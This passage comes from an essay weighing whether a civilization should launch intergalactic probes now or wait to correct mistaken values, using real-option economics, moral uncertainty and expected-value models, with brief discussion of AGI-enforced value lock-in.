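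A ship that already travels at a steady 99% of light speed can become only about 1% faster. Measured by reachable volume, that gain could justify waiting at most about 165 million years, and engineers would never achieve all of it. Beren calculates that ships at 90% of light speed could reach 72% of the greatest possible volume and ships at 99% could reach 97%, and concludes that a speed between those two is probably best, given the energy, shielding and braking required.

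Beren's percentages assume a steady speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes leave at 99% of light speed and get no farther than 13.3 billion light-years, compared with Ord's 16.5 billion for light. Even allowing for the slightly different cosmological figures they use, the probes would miss at least a third of the volume that light could reach. Some of that volume is still worth pursuing. By the rocket equation above, an antimatter probe that has to stop from 99.9% of light speed would weigh about 24 kilograms at the start of braking, compared with 3.2 kilograms at 99%. Waiting for faster ships makes sense for longer with coasting probes than Beren's figures imply, but it eventually stops making sense for them too. A civilization that kept waiting after that point would need another reason, such as doubt about its values.

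Another objection is that early settlements could speed up the research. More stars mean more energy, more laboratories and more people (or machines) to work in them, so a civilization that stays at home may develop fast ships later than one that spreads out. This is a good argument for settling nearby stars but a poor one for sending slow ships to other galaxies. At half the speed of light, a probe could cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, so researchers across the galaxy could work for most of a million-year wait. If a ship travelling at 95% of light speed founded a settlement in Andromeda, its results wouldn't reach home until more than five million years after launch, when the research should already be finished.

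Building slow ships may also be the only way to learn how to build fast ones. One reader of Centauri Dreams compared the problem to buying a computer: it always makes sense for one buyer to wait for next year's model, but if everybody waited, manufacturers would have no sales to pay for developing it. A civilization could learn some of what it needs by testing engines close to home, though it would be hard to test for a billion-year flight.

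A civilization can also launch twice. Kennedy suggested that several launches with different arrival times would encourage travellers, who could expect others either to welcome them or to follow soon after. Beren expects a civilization to send easier, slower probes first and fast ones to the most distant galaxies later. That is theoretically the wrong order, since the most distant galaxies go out of reach first, but Beren thinks it matters little over a few thousand years. Armstrong's calculation shows that the second fleet is worth sending even after a very long wait, but it gives no reason to delay the first. The first fleet would use few resources, reach the nearest galaxies sooner and guard against competitors who don't wait. The only reason to hold it back would be that its builders might be wrong about what they want those galaxies for.

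## How much mistaken values could cost

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays he partly wrote with Fin Moorhouse, that if the builders of a first fleet were wrong about what to use galaxies for, the loss would probably be large. It would be very small if most prosperous futures were about equally good. He puts the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than a tenth of the value it could.

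If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and a surviving future would have 10% of the value of the best one, removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. The same reasoning applies to when to launch. If galaxies settled now would have 10% of their potential value, a wait that raised this to 11% would justify up to a 9% risk of extinction.

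### Why one error could be enough

The low estimate depends partly on an argument in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series. The argument starts with a future that would delight most people today, in which a hundred billion very happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and animals suffer little. The essay calls this "common-sense utopia" and then considers how such a world could still miss most of what was possible.

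One risk is giving the wrong rights to digital minds, which may eventually far outnumber biological ones. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds could have much worse lives than they otherwise might. If digital minds instead get full voting rights, they could multiply and soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important.

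Another possible mistake concerns well-being. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires or things like knowledge and friendship, but today they can all recommend medicine and education. They would no longer agree on what to recommend to a civilization that could design minds from scratch. It could fill galaxies with blissful beings who have no knowledge or loving relationships, which would be close to ideal if a good life consists of pleasant experiences but nearly worthless if it consists of things like knowledge and friendship.

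Even the rule for dividing up star systems could be a serious mistake. Letting whoever arrives first keep them may leave a few aggressive groups with nearly everything, while giving everyone an equal share may hand many of the systems to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would object to both rules because they would want most of the cosmos left alone. Forethought argues that often no option is safe on most reasonable moral views, but doesn't say which answers are right.

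A simple model shows how one mistake could matter so much. Suppose the value of the future is a product of $N$ independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_N$$

MacAskill gives an example with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If the third score were 0.9, the product would be about 0.64, so that one low score removes about 97% of the value.

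If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03. Forethought treats the 99.9th percentile future, worth 0.48, as the best feasible one. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

These results depend heavily on multiplying the factors. If the factors added up instead, the civilization in MacAskill's example would have achieved 78% of what was possible. The results also depend on the factors being independent, though a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better on other questions too. If all five factors rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32. Forethought defends multiplying by comparing the civilization to a person who has chronic pain or severe depression but whose life is otherwise ideal.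 The comparison is reasonable, although few people would say that such a life had lost 97% of its value.

Even a much weaker version would justify a long delay. Suppose there is an even chance that a civilization's aims contain the error in MacAskill's example, and that waiting ten thousand years carries a 1% risk of disaster. Waiting would be worthwhile if the civilization had slightly more than a 1% chance of correcting the error if it was there, provided it didn't introduce new errors in the meantime.

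### When more galaxies stop adding value

How value grows with resources also affects whether most prosperous futures are nearly as good as the best. Forethought measures value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future scores below 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it isn't obvious that common-sense utopia scores below 0.5.

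If value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no farther would have only one 20-billionth of the value available in the affectable universe. But this matters little when deciding whether to launch now or in ten thousand years, because the civilization could reach nearly all the galaxies either way, so the choice depends on how well it would use each of them.

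Forethought argues that a few uses of a galaxy are probably far better than the rest, just as a few cities are far larger than most. If the best use is a hundred times as good as a typical pleasant one, a universe full of typical pleasant galaxies achieves 1% of its potential value. The essay cites a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about how much better some uses of a galaxy could be than others, but there is little better evidence available.

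If value levels off as more galaxies are used well, mistakes can do much less harm. Suppose $x$ well-used galaxies are worth $x/(x+1)$, so that value approaches 1 but never reaches it. A civilization that used twenty galaxies well and wasted all the others would lose less than 5% of the maximum value. Delay and haste would then both lose almost no value, as long as a few groups get things right. The danger is that every galaxy follows the same mistaken plan.

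Forethought argues that few plausible moral views are this forgiving. The ceiling might apply to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilizations far out of reach. Humanity would then change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve relating value to resources is almost straight over such a small range. In practice, the value humanity adds would again be proportional to the resources it uses.

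The other possibility is that the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds. The result then depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose one future has ten units of good and one of bad, and a second has five units of good and no bad. Subtracting the bad before applying the formula above gives the first future 0.90 and the second 0.83, so the first is better. Applying the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtracting gives the first 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second still 0.83, so the second is better.

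Counting good and bad separately makes the view extremely strict about suffering. If one solar system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one solar system of misery anywhere in the affectable universe is enough to get halfway to the floor. Subtracting the bad from the good first is less strict. But it oddly implies that if a million good galaxies and a million equally bad ones cancelled out, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

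Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But they concede that the proportional view has odd consequences too. On that view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader who finds that absurd may prefer a forgiving view despite its problems, and would then have much less reason to fear mistaken values.

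### How an error could last

A large error would matter less if later generations could fix it. Finnveden and colleagues argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could prevent such a fix. They think AGI would let people preserve detailed values perfectly and build institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

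The mechanism begins with a written statement of goals, such as a constitution. Its backers train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They then either give the AGI control over the army and police or make sure every military and police robot obeys the same constitution. They store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single fire or attack can destroy it.

Digital error correction keeps the copies accurate. Suppose each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a particular bit between checks. If the system restores each bit by majority vote, it will get that bit wrong in only about three out of a trillion checks.

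Copying alone doesn't prevent drift, because the AIs doing the work will learn and change. The remedy is to reload the stored original from time to time and have it examine its successors, as if a court could consult a constitution's drafters whenever judges disagreed about its meaning. According to Finnveden and colleagues, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then interrupt the institution.

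A probe could carry all of this. Settlers in a distant galaxy could check themselves against the original for as long as they had power to run it, and under defence-dominance nobody could force them to change. The first step, giving such a powerful AI exactly the intended goals, is the hardest because nobody yet knows how to do it. If the builders got it wrong, the copying and checking would preserve the wrong goals just as accurately.

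People can entrench themselves gradually too. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more. People may also become able to edit their own minds. A zealot could then make his faith immune to evidence, and if he lived indefinitely, he might still hold power and the same faith a million years later.

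MacAskill estimates that this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the long-run future by about a third. If $V$ is that value and $C$ is everything that happens this century, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V)=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(V\mid C)\right]+\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[V\mid C]\right)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew how the century had gone. The second is the uncertainty that this knowledge would remove, which he thinks is about a third of the total. He attributes most of that third to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a small group gaining lasting control of the world. The one-third figure is his personal judgement. It implies that two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, so the standard deviation of possible outcomes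 would fall by only about 18%.

### If there is no moral truth to find

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, and they may wonder what a civilization could discover by waiting, because if there are no moral facts, its values can't be wrong about them.

People can regret a decision without believing in moral facts. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist can replace the idea of a correct moral view with the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. If she fills a galaxy with digital servants who are suffering, and would have been horrified to learn this, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

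Anti-realism weakens the hope that a civilization will come to agree on values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who have both decided that only happiness matters. They would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest, out of a vast number that nobody has ever had, and on what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there are no facts to guide them, there is little reason to expect them to reach the same answers.

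People may agree today only because nobody has reflected very much. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Ten thousand years of reflection could likewise leave people disagreeing more than when they began. On the simplest form of subjectivism, where "better" just means "what I prefer now", any resulting change in society's values would be a loss.

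Even if moral realism is true, waiting might not lead people to act on the moral truth. Forethought expects that this truth would strike most people as very strange. They might come to believe it and do nothing about it, so a civilization could find the right answer while it waited and still launch its original fleet. If moral beliefs do motivate people automatically, people might avoid learning anything that would require sacrifices.

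Anti-realists therefore have less reason to wait for agreement, but still have reason to wait for facts. Finding out which digital minds can suffer, for example, would help people with many different values.

### Agreement instead of a long wait

People who never agree about ethics may still be able to trade. Forethought gives the example of a majority who want a common-sense utopia and a minority who want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

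Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a less lopsided case involving wild animals. One side wants to eliminate the animals' suffering, and the other wants to preserve nature as it is. If they fight with equal chances of winning, each expects 50 points out of 100. If they cooperate, they can eliminate most of the suffering in ways that the nature lovers mind least, and each side gets 60 points for certain.

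These bargains work because the two sides want different things. If both want as many galaxies as possible, and each has its own specific use for them, they have little to exchange. Similar people may find it harder to trade than very different ones. Two groups who both want to fill space with temples, but to different gods, will compete for the same galaxies.

Greater wealth might help, since people who have all they want for themselves could spend the rest on others. Forethought doubts this, because billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. In the future, some of them might just want more galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives more reason for hope about coordination. People who each prefer to spend on themselves might all be better off if everyone agreed to fund things they all care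 about somewhat, and the gains from such agreements are a tentative reason to spread power widely.

The prospect of trade has made MacAskill more optimistic. He once thought that if humanity survived, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. After hearing some of the arguments about trade, he moved closer to 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5–10%, which still means losing 90–95% of the potential value.

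Trade could also make the wait much shorter. Groups might do better to start negotiating early, while many people would still accept a comfortable life in exchange for giving up claims to distant galaxies. But people might give up those claims before they understand why they might want them. The groups would also need to agree before the probes leave, because nobody could renegotiate with settlers too far away to reply.

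### When reflection makes things worse

Waiting can introduce moral errors as well as remove them. Forethought warns of ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them, and so stable that nobody gives them up. *No Easy Eutopia* adds that a society could become so anxious about moral error that it suppresses the freedom and openness it needs for progress.

How much this matters depends on how likely the civilization was to be right in the first place. Let $a$ be the chance that its aims are already sound, $c$ the chance that waiting corrects unsound aims, and $d$ the chance that waiting corrupts sound ones. If both changes involve the same amount of value, waiting improves the aims on average only when

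$$(1-a)\,c > a\,d$$

If a civilization is 50% likely to have the right values, waiting improves its odds as long as it corrects errors more reliably than it introduces them. If it is 90% likely to have the right values, it must be more than nine times as likely to correct wrong values as to abandon right ones. Justified confidence in today's values is therefore an argument against waiting.

People judge the past by today's values, so they would be likely to see moral progress whatever had happened. This weakens the evidence from history that reflection usually improves values, such as the banning of slavery almost everywhere and the rights women have gained. Forethought also gives an example of apparent decline. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Much past progress happened because oppressed people organized and spoke up for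 themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

### A galaxy of ancient Greeks

Some people accept that their values may be flawed but would still rather launch than wait. In an online discussion of intergalactic travel, one participant imagined that the ancient Greeks could have sent a self-replicating probe to a galaxy about to go out of reach. He would rather they had sent it and filled that galaxy with ancient Greek morality than lost the chance to reach it.

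For that one galaxy, the argument is persuasive if life there would be better than no life at all. This isn't obvious, since many people in ancient Greece were slaves, but most people would probably not wish that ancient Greece had never existed.

The argument is much weaker for the rest of the universe. If the Greeks had waited 2,500 years, they would have lost about 7,500 galaxies, roughly one in two million of those they could have reached. Anyone who thinks slavery was a serious wrong should expect its abolition to improve life in the remaining galaxies by far more than one part in two million. The example supports sending probes to galaxies that are about to go out of reach, but it gives no reason to settle the others in a hurry.

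### Outcomes worse than nothing

A future full of suffering could be worse than an empty universe, so even a small chance of one can outweigh a large chance of a good future. Suppose launching now has a 90% chance of a future worth 1, a 9% chance of a future worth 0, and a 1% chance of a future worth −100. The expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so it would be better never to launch.

In this case, waiting could be better than launching now even if it carried a high risk of extinction. If waiting halved the chance of the terrible future but carried a 50% risk of extinction, its expected value would be 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is still higher than that of launching now.

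The conclusion depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. Based on unfinished work, MacAskill reports that he would weight suffering about four to ten times as heavily as happiness. If the terrible future were worth between −4 and −10, a 1% chance of it would lower the expected value by only 0.04 to 0.1, and launching now would still be far better than never launching.

Forethought compares two strategies under three moral views. A cautious strategy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the essay's illustrative values give these results:

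| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Cautious strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | about −999 |

Someone who gives the three views equal weight and averages the results will choose caution, because the −999 outweighs the other values. But this average uses a scale on which the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. Forethought also tries a scale on which a given amount of suffering is equally bad on the first and third views. The best future then counts for much more on the first view, and the ambitious strategy scores far higher. Adding possible dystopias therefore doesn't automatically favour caution, though it makes the decision much more sensitive to small probabilities.

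Terrible outcomes can happen even if nobody wants them for their own sake. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies, and if he refuses, she might do it to show that her threats are serious. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that such threats could be hard to prevent and could leave the future worse than nothing. More time for moral reflection wouldn't necessarily help. Alice's threat works only if Bob cares about animals, so a civilization that became more compassionate while it waited, without finding a way to stop extortion, would give people like Alice more to threaten.

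## The launch decision as a real option

Since the 1970s economists have studied a smaller version of this choice. A government that can dam a valley, or a firm that can build a factory, has to decide whether to go ahead or wait until it knows more. If the project is hard to undo, even a positive expected return justifies starting only if it exceeds what the decision-maker could expect from waiting. Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to make such an investment a real option, by analogy with options on shares. Its option value is the extra value of keeping the choice open while useful information may still arrive.

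### Canals, forests and factories

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a canal through Everglades National Park. Once the canal is dug, nobody can restore the ecology, but a government that puts it off can still build it later. Because building this year rules out building next year, the government should compare building now with the best it could do by waiting, rather than ask only whether benefits exceed costs.

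Two 1974 papers established the principle that someone who expects to learn more before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Economists call Henry's result the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in experimental subjects' choices, though this is evidence about how people behave rather than how they should.

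The mathematics is short. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, considers a planner who can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide again next period. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the planner doesn't yet know, and let $B(1,\theta)$ and $B(0,\theta)$ be the later benefits of developed and undeveloped land. A planner who will learn $\theta$ before deciding can pick the better use in every case. One who decides on today's averages has to pick a single use for all cases. The difference is the option value:

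$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]\big\}\;\ge\;0$$

The value of learning $\theta$ can't be negative, because a planner who learns it can still do what she would have done otherwise. This value also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages.

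Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed the theory for firms. In a simple version, a factory costs $1,000 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 this year, and from next year its price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal chances. With a 10% discount rate, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields a net $100. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $295 today, so the firm does better to wait even though building now is profitable.

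Fisher argued that the option value in this kind of model is equivalent to the one in the environmental models. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this and splits the firm's option value into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. For the factory above, information is worth about $205 and a year's postponement costs about $9, so the firm gains $195 by waiting. In space settlement, moral reflection falls under the value of information. Armstrong's faster ships are a benefit of postponement itself, and the receding galaxies are a drawback of it, because both would matter even if nobody had any doubts about values.

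McDonald and Siegel worked out how large the margin over cost should be when news arrives continuously. Let $V$ be the present value of a project's benefits and $F$ its cost. Suppose $V$ grows by an average of $\alpha$ a year but fluctuates at random with yearly variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the discount rate. The best policy is to invest as soon as $V$ reaches $V^*$, where

$$\frac{V^*}{F}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac12-\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2\rho}{\sigma^2}}$$

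If benefits have no trend and their variance equals the discount rate, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the investor should wait until benefits are double the cost. McDonald and Siegel set both at 2%, a variance they consider reasonable because the stock market's is about 4%. To someone free to wait, a project whose benefits equal its cost would be worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. The published version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), finds the same two-to-one threshold for risk-averse investors with diversified holdings.

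They also allow for the benefits suddenly falling to zero, as when a competitor's better product makes an invention worthless. A yearly chance $\lambda$ of such a collapse has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ to the discount rate. With their 2% figures and no trend, a 10% yearly chance of collapse lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.33. The danger of collapse therefore weakens the case for waiting, but even a severe danger does not eliminate it.

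The doubling rule isn't enough to decide when to launch probes. It depends on how much a project's value fluctuates from year to year, and nobody has a comparable figure for the value of a galaxy. It also depends on discounting. If benefits have no trend, an investor with a discount rate of zero who faces no danger should never invest, because the threshold becomes infinite. Bostrom and many others who care about the distant future reject discounting, so their only reasons to stop waiting are the hazard rate and the delay cost. A simpler model, in which only people's knowledge changes, makes both easier to see.

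### When a mistaken launch does harm

Suppose that launching is worth 100 if a civilization's values are right and −50 if they are mistaken, that never launching is worth 0, and that the civilization thinks its values are 60% likely to be right. If it launches now, it can expect

$$0.6\times100+0.4\times(-50)=40$$

If it waits until it knows for certain, it will launch only if its values turn out to be right:

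$$0.6\times100+0.4\times0=60$$

Launching now has an expected value of 40, so it passes the ordinary test of being above zero. But waiting is worth 60, which is 20 more, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 50. If waiting were dangerous, the civilization should still accept up to a one-in-three chance of losing everything, because two-thirds of 60 is 40.

The model assumes perfect information, which no one can count on, and this exaggerates the value of waiting. But the model also understates that value, because it lets a civilization that finds its values mistaken cancel the launch but not correct the plan. If reflection also revealed the right values, the launch would be worth 100 whether or not the original values were mistaken, and waiting would be worth 60 more than launching now, rather than 20 more.

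### When a mistaken launch still has some value

Many people think a galaxy settled under mistaken values would be better than an empty one. If such a galaxy is worth 10, launching now is worth $0.6\times100+0.4\times10=64$. The right to cancel is then worth nothing, because even a mistaken launch is better than none, and waiting can help only if it leads to a better plan.

Suppose ten thousand years of reflection would raise the chance of launching with the right values from 0.6 to 0.7. Waiting is then worth $0.7\times100+0.3\times10=73$, before allowing for any risk. The galaxies that recede in the meantime cost about two parts in a million, which takes 0.00015 off the 73. This is far too little to matter. Waiting therefore wins unless the chance $c$ of a catastrophe during the wait is large enough that

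$$73\,(1-c)<64$$

or $c$ is above about 12%. Spread evenly over ten thousand years, that is a hazard rate of about 1 in 76,000 a year. At the rate of one in a million used earlier as an illustration, the total risk would be only 1%, and waiting would still be worth about 72.

None of the inputs is a measurement, so it is worth seeing how far the answer moves when they change:

| Worth of a mistaken launch | Chance of being right after waiting | Launch now | Wait, before risk | Break-even chance of catastrophe | Break-even hazard rate |
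|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 64 | 73 | 12% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 14% | 1 in 65,000 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 80 | 85 | 6% | 1 in 165,000 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 96 | 97 | 1% | 1 in 965,000 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 64 | 64.9 | 1.4% | 1 in 716,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 64 | 100 | 36% | 1 in 22,000 |

The answer depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be and how much reflection helps. If most prosperous futures are nearly as good as the best, or if ten thousand years of thought add only one percentage point, a total risk of little more than 1% is enough to favour launching now. Even in these cases, the loss of receding galaxies is far too small to decide the matter.

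The improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 means that the plan people adopt after reflecting is more likely to be right than their present plan. The civilization can't expect to grow more confident in its present plan, because if it expected that, it should be more confident already, so the improvement requires a real chance that people will change their minds. Suppose there are only two candidate plans, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance, and that reflection picks out the right plan 70% of the time, whichever it is. Then there is a 46% chance that reflection will favour B. If it does, B will have about a 61% chance of being right, so people should switch.

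If reflection were right only 60% of the time, a verdict for B would make the two plans look equally good. Nobody would have a reason to switch, so the wait would be worth nothing. A civilization that intends to reflect for ten thousand years but can't seriously imagine abandoning its plan therefore can't expect the 0.7.

### If launching doesn't end the danger

The 12% figure assumes that all danger ends at launch. That would be roughly true of an asteroid impact, since it can't destroy settlements in other galaxies. But it might not be true of a hostile AI that could follow the probes, or of a danger the probes carried with them.

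Let $k$ be the share of the danger that would ruin the future even if the civilization launched now. Launching is then worth $64(1-kc)$ and waiting $73(1-c)$, and the two are equal when

$$c=\frac{9}{73-64k}$$

| Share of the danger that launching leaves in place | Break-even chance of catastrophe | Break-even hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1 in 76,000 |
| Half | 22% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Nine-tenths | 58% | 1 in 11,000 |
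| All | waiting always wins | none |

People who want to launch early for safety therefore need to show that launching would make the civilization safer, not only that the hazard rate is high. If launching leaves nine-tenths of the danger in place, waiting could still be the better choice even when catastrophe during the wait is more likely than not. The case for launching early is weaker still if launching adds dangers of its own.

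The model also treats every catastrophe as a total loss. A civilization might instead survive but lose control of its future to someone who then launches with mistaken values. The break-even chance, which is 12% in the model, rises to 14% if that outcome is worth 10 and falls to 7% if it is worth −50.

In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when a planner can develop part of the land. A civilization could likewise settle a few nearby stars for safety and leave the galaxies for later. If those settlements removed most of the risk, it would have little reason to hurry with the rest.

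### How long to keep waiting

A wait of exactly ten thousand years is arbitrary, and a civilization could stop sooner or carry on. As with Kennedy's starships, another year is worthwhile as long as it gains more than it loses. If $W(t)$ is the worth of launching after $t$ years, $h$ is the hazard rate and $d$ is the fraction of value lost each year to delay, the time to launch comes when

$$\frac{W'(t)}{W(t)}=h+d$$

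Suppose that the chance of being right starts at 0.6 and can never exceed 0.8, and that each ten thousand years closes half of the remaining gap. It passes 0.7 on schedule, and

$$W(t)=82-18\times2^{-t/10{,}000}$$

With a hazard rate of 1 in 76,000, the best choice is to launch after about 4,600 years. This is worth just over 1% more than launching now or waiting the full ten thousand years, which are equally good, as before. If the hazard rate is above about 1 in 51,000, the civilization should launch at once, and at one in a million it should wait almost 40,000 years. If there is no hazard, the receding galaxies become the reason to stop waiting, and it should launch after about 160,000 years.

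These dates depend entirely on an invented learning curve, but they illustrate that the early years of reflection are worth the most. A danger that would make a ten-thousand-year wait foolish might therefore still leave time for a shorter one.

### What removes the value of waiting

According to Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, economists in this tradition start by assuming that returns are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, and the investor can choose when to make it. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would gain nothing if the investor could always get the money back. For the same reason, the case for delaying a launch would be weaker if settlers could reliably recall or redirect their probes.

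Uncertainty and irreversibility don't justify waiting if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The OECD, which advises governments on cost-benefit analysis, treats the chance to gather new information as a separate requirement. According to the EA Forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, the strength of the case for delay depends on how much better the later decision is likely to be. In the model above, if the chance of being right stays at 0.6, any risk makes waiting worse than launching.

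Some things might be impossible to learn without acting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces the information. A civilization might likewise find that it can't judge a way of life for digital minds until some of them are living it. But it could try that around one star without filling a galaxy. This objection to waiting is stronger for effects that appear only at enormous scale or after millions of years, which no experiment at home could reproduce.

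Waiting also gains nothing if the people who eventually decide ignore what was learned, however good the philosophy. Suppose, in the example of the two plans, that people switch only half the time when reflection favours B. The chance of launching with the right plan then rises to 0.65 instead of 0.7. Waiting is worth 68.5, and the break-even chance of catastrophe falls from 12% to under 7%.

The comparison with firms is weakest on the question of who makes the later decision. A firm that postpones a factory expects its future managers to want profits too, so it can trust them to use what they learn. The people who decide in ten thousand years may not share any of the aims of those who chose to wait. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision if the owner makes the later choice herself and keeps the same goals, but it can if the choice passes to successors with different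 goals. If the values of the people who eventually launch had only a 55% chance of being right, by the standards of those who chose to wait, waiting would be worth 59.5 even with no risk.

Rivals can take away the freedom to choose when to launch. McDonald and Siegel describe a firm whose project loses value on average while it waits, because competitors are preparing to enter the market. Such expected losses reduce the value of waiting but don't necessarily eliminate it. With their 2% figures, if a project's benefits shrink by 5% a year, the investor should still wait until the benefits are about 1.2 times the cost. In the launch model, if rivals would waste whatever they took, losing 12% of the galaxies to them would cancel the benefit of reflection.

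Waiting can be irreversible too. The Everglades argument works because a government that doesn't build the canal this year can build it next year. A civilization that wants to wait ten thousand years would have to stop everyone from launching, and an authority strong enough to do that might never give up its power. If a permanent ban left the galaxies empty, a 12% chance of one would be as bad as a 12% chance of extinction.

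### What moral information is worth

The same calculation can put a value on moral inquiry. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should give each a degree of belief and, where the theories allow it, choose the action with the highest expected value across them. Moral inquiry is then worthwhile if it might improve a decision by enough to justify the resources it uses.

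The launch model fits this approach closely. Suppose that plan A fills galaxies with blissful minds and plan B fills them with varied lives that include knowledge and friendship. A civilization is 60% confident in a theory on which only pleasure matters and 40% confident in one on which many things do. Plan A is worth 100 on the first theory and 10 on the second, while plan B is worth 10 on the first and 100 on the second. The expected value is then 64 for plan A and 46 for plan B, so the civilization would choose A if it launched now. If it learned which theory is true before launching, the launch would be worth 100. This information is therefore worth 36, and the civilization should accept up to a 36% risk to get it.

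But these numbers are comparable only if 100 on one theory is the same amount of value as 100 on the other, and it isn't clear what would make that true. Suppose ten times as much is at stake on the second theory, so that varied lives are worth 1,000 and bliss is worth 100. With the same galaxies and the same evidence, plan B is now worth 406 and plan A only 100, so the civilization should choose B even though it thinks the second theory is probably false. Perfect information would raise the expected value to 460, and the greatest risk worth taking falls to about 12%.

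MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think people can sometimes make such comparisons. For theories that measure value precisely but share no common scale, they propose adjusting each one so that its verdicts have the same variance. Here that would undo the multiplication by ten and restore the original answer. This is a reasonable way to stop a theory from winning just because its numbers are large, but it also stops a theory from counting for more when the stakes really are higher under it.

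### Whether moral doubt can have a probability

A probability such as 0.6 can apply to an ethical claim because it describes what people know. Some people doubt this because ethical truths aren't random. The price of widgets next year depends on events that haven't happened yet, but if pleasure is the only good, it always was. A digit of π that nobody has calculated isn't random either, yet people can sensibly bet on it.

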